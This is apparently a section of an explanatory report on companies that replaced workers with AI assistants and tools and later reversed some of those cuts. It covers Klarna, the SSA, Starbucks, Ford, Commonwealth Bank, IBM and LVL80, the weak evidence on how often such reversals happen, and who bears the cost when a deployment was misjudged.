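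Despite these gaps, the chatbot appears to have met the agency's need to answer routine questions from millions of people who might otherwise have waited for an employee. The task probably suited it because the list of questions was short, the agency reviewed transcripts to find problems, and callers could still ask for a person during working hours. The audit provides much stronger evidence of how many people the agency served than of how many employees it could do without.

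### Repeated errors and lapsed checks

Klarna's assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in a month and was said to match 700 employees, which implies about 3,300 conversations per employee. An employee who misunderstood a policy would give wrong answers only to their own customers, while the assistant could repeat the mistake in any of the 2.3 million conversations to which the policy applied. This risk is inferred from the assistant's scale, and Klarna reported no such error. Once noticed, the mistake would also be easier to fix, because the company could correct one set of instructions instead of retraining hundreds of people.

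Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* that Starbucks introduced a faulty AI stock-counting tool across the country before scrapping it. On 3 April 2026, Starbucks told NomadGo, the 30-person start-up that had built the tool, of the decision. Gradual deployment limits such damage, but only if the first sites resemble the rest, because a tool that counts cartons correctly in a few tidy stockrooms may still miscount in many crowded ones.

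Human review is supposed to catch such errors, but reviewers may stop checking properly when a system is usually right. Someone who reviews fifty refunds a day from an agent with 99% accuracy will get a wrong one about every two days, and may soon start approving refunds without opening the orders. The company's records would still show that a person had approved every refund. Neither these four companies nor the SSA audit documents reviewers lapsing in this way, so the argument has no direct evidence from these cases.

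A company can test whether reviewers catch errors by slipping known errors into their queue and counting how many they find. Alarms need a different test because operators get no signal when the system misses a fault. At Ford, somebody has to inspect a sample of the parts that the vision system passed.

### How common reversals are

Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, writes that companies reverse AI-related job cuts often enough for the practice to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", but that its frequency is hard to know. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that makes employment tests, told the Associated Press that firms don't always publicise a reversal, because their shareholders may have liked the cuts.

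The best available figure comes from a survey by the recruitment company Robert Half, reported in Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). Just under one in three US and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later hired for the same or a similar one. Their most common reasons were that AI needed more human oversight than expected and that they still needed people with institutional knowledge and skill in managing relationships. As a recruiter, Robert Half benefits from the message that companies need to rehire. The survey implies that more than two thirds of these managers had not rehired, either because the cut worked, because it was too early to tell, or because colleagues had absorbed the work.

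According to Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, the research company Forrester found that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI, and it forecasts that companies will quietly reverse half of such layoffs. The 55% figure is compatible with Robert Half's result, since an employer can regret a layoff without reversing it.

Individual cases don't show how often deployments fail. Reporters are more likely to write about a famous company that reverses itself than about one whose software answers routine questions without trouble, which makes failure look more common than it is. Quiet rehiring makes it look less common. The same company can also be cited as both a success and a failure. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, reports that IBM's human resources agent answers 94% of queries while the company triples its graduate hiring. Information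 Age lists IBM among the firms that had to rehire, because its bots could not do tasks that required empathy.

It is also unclear how many of these cuts were made because of AI. The Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of using AI as cover for cutting costs, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. If the union was right, the reversal is evidence about the bank's staffing needs but provides little evidence of what the voice bot could do.

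Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) describes a Fair Work Commission ruling on a redundancy that had mixed reasons. LVL80, a Sydney company that supplies tower cranes, made a contracts administrator's position redundant partly because AI could do some of its functions. But the company had started recruiting a senior lawyer less than three months earlier, and the worker had worried that the two roles would overlap. Other employees took over some of the duties. The worker argued that negotiation and commercial judgement could not be fully automated. The Commission found the dismissal unfair because of how the company had handled it, rather than how well AI could do the job. The company had consulted the worker in a single meeting of at most 30 minutes, after it had effectively made its decision, and had not properly considered the worker for a vacant post.

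Better models might now avoid some of these failures. Klarna launched its assistant in early 2024, and Ford began hiring veterans in about 2023, so neither case is good evidence of what the systems of December 2026 can do. A more capable assistant might well satisfy the customers whom Klarna's assistant disappointed. But Commonwealth Bank underestimated how much work its staff still had, and a company could make the same mistake with a much better bot.

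### Who pays when the measurement was wrong

An employer that cuts too many staff saves on wages immediately, but much of the early harm falls on other people. At Commonwealth Bank, the 45 employees spent weeks unsure whether they would have an income, and their colleagues worked overtime to cover the calls. The bank lost the saving it had planned and had to apologise. At the SSA, callers lost time, although the surge in calls and the loss of staff contributed more to this than the chatbot did.

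Ford paid for a large part of its quality problems itself, because warranties and recall laws return much of the expense to the manufacturer. Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, though Ford has not attributed a particular share of this to its automated checks. Car owners still lost time, and some drove unsafe vehicles. A customer who gives up on a chatbot usually has no similar claim against the company. The company may record the chat as finished, so it has less reason to find out that it measured the wrong thing.

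Legal protection for dismissed workers can be modest too. The Commission awarded the administrator at LVL80 just under A$18,000, about six weeks' pay on a salary of A$155,000. Dismissed workers may not get their old jobs back even when the posts are restored, since Forrester expects companies to fill many of them offshore or at significantly lower wages. Beaumont, however, has seen people who are willing to return ask for more money. Brooks Holtom, a professor of management at Georgetown University, suggests that they also ask for a renewable one-year contract with a payment if the company ends it early, which would leave the employer bearing more of the cost if it misjudged the software again.
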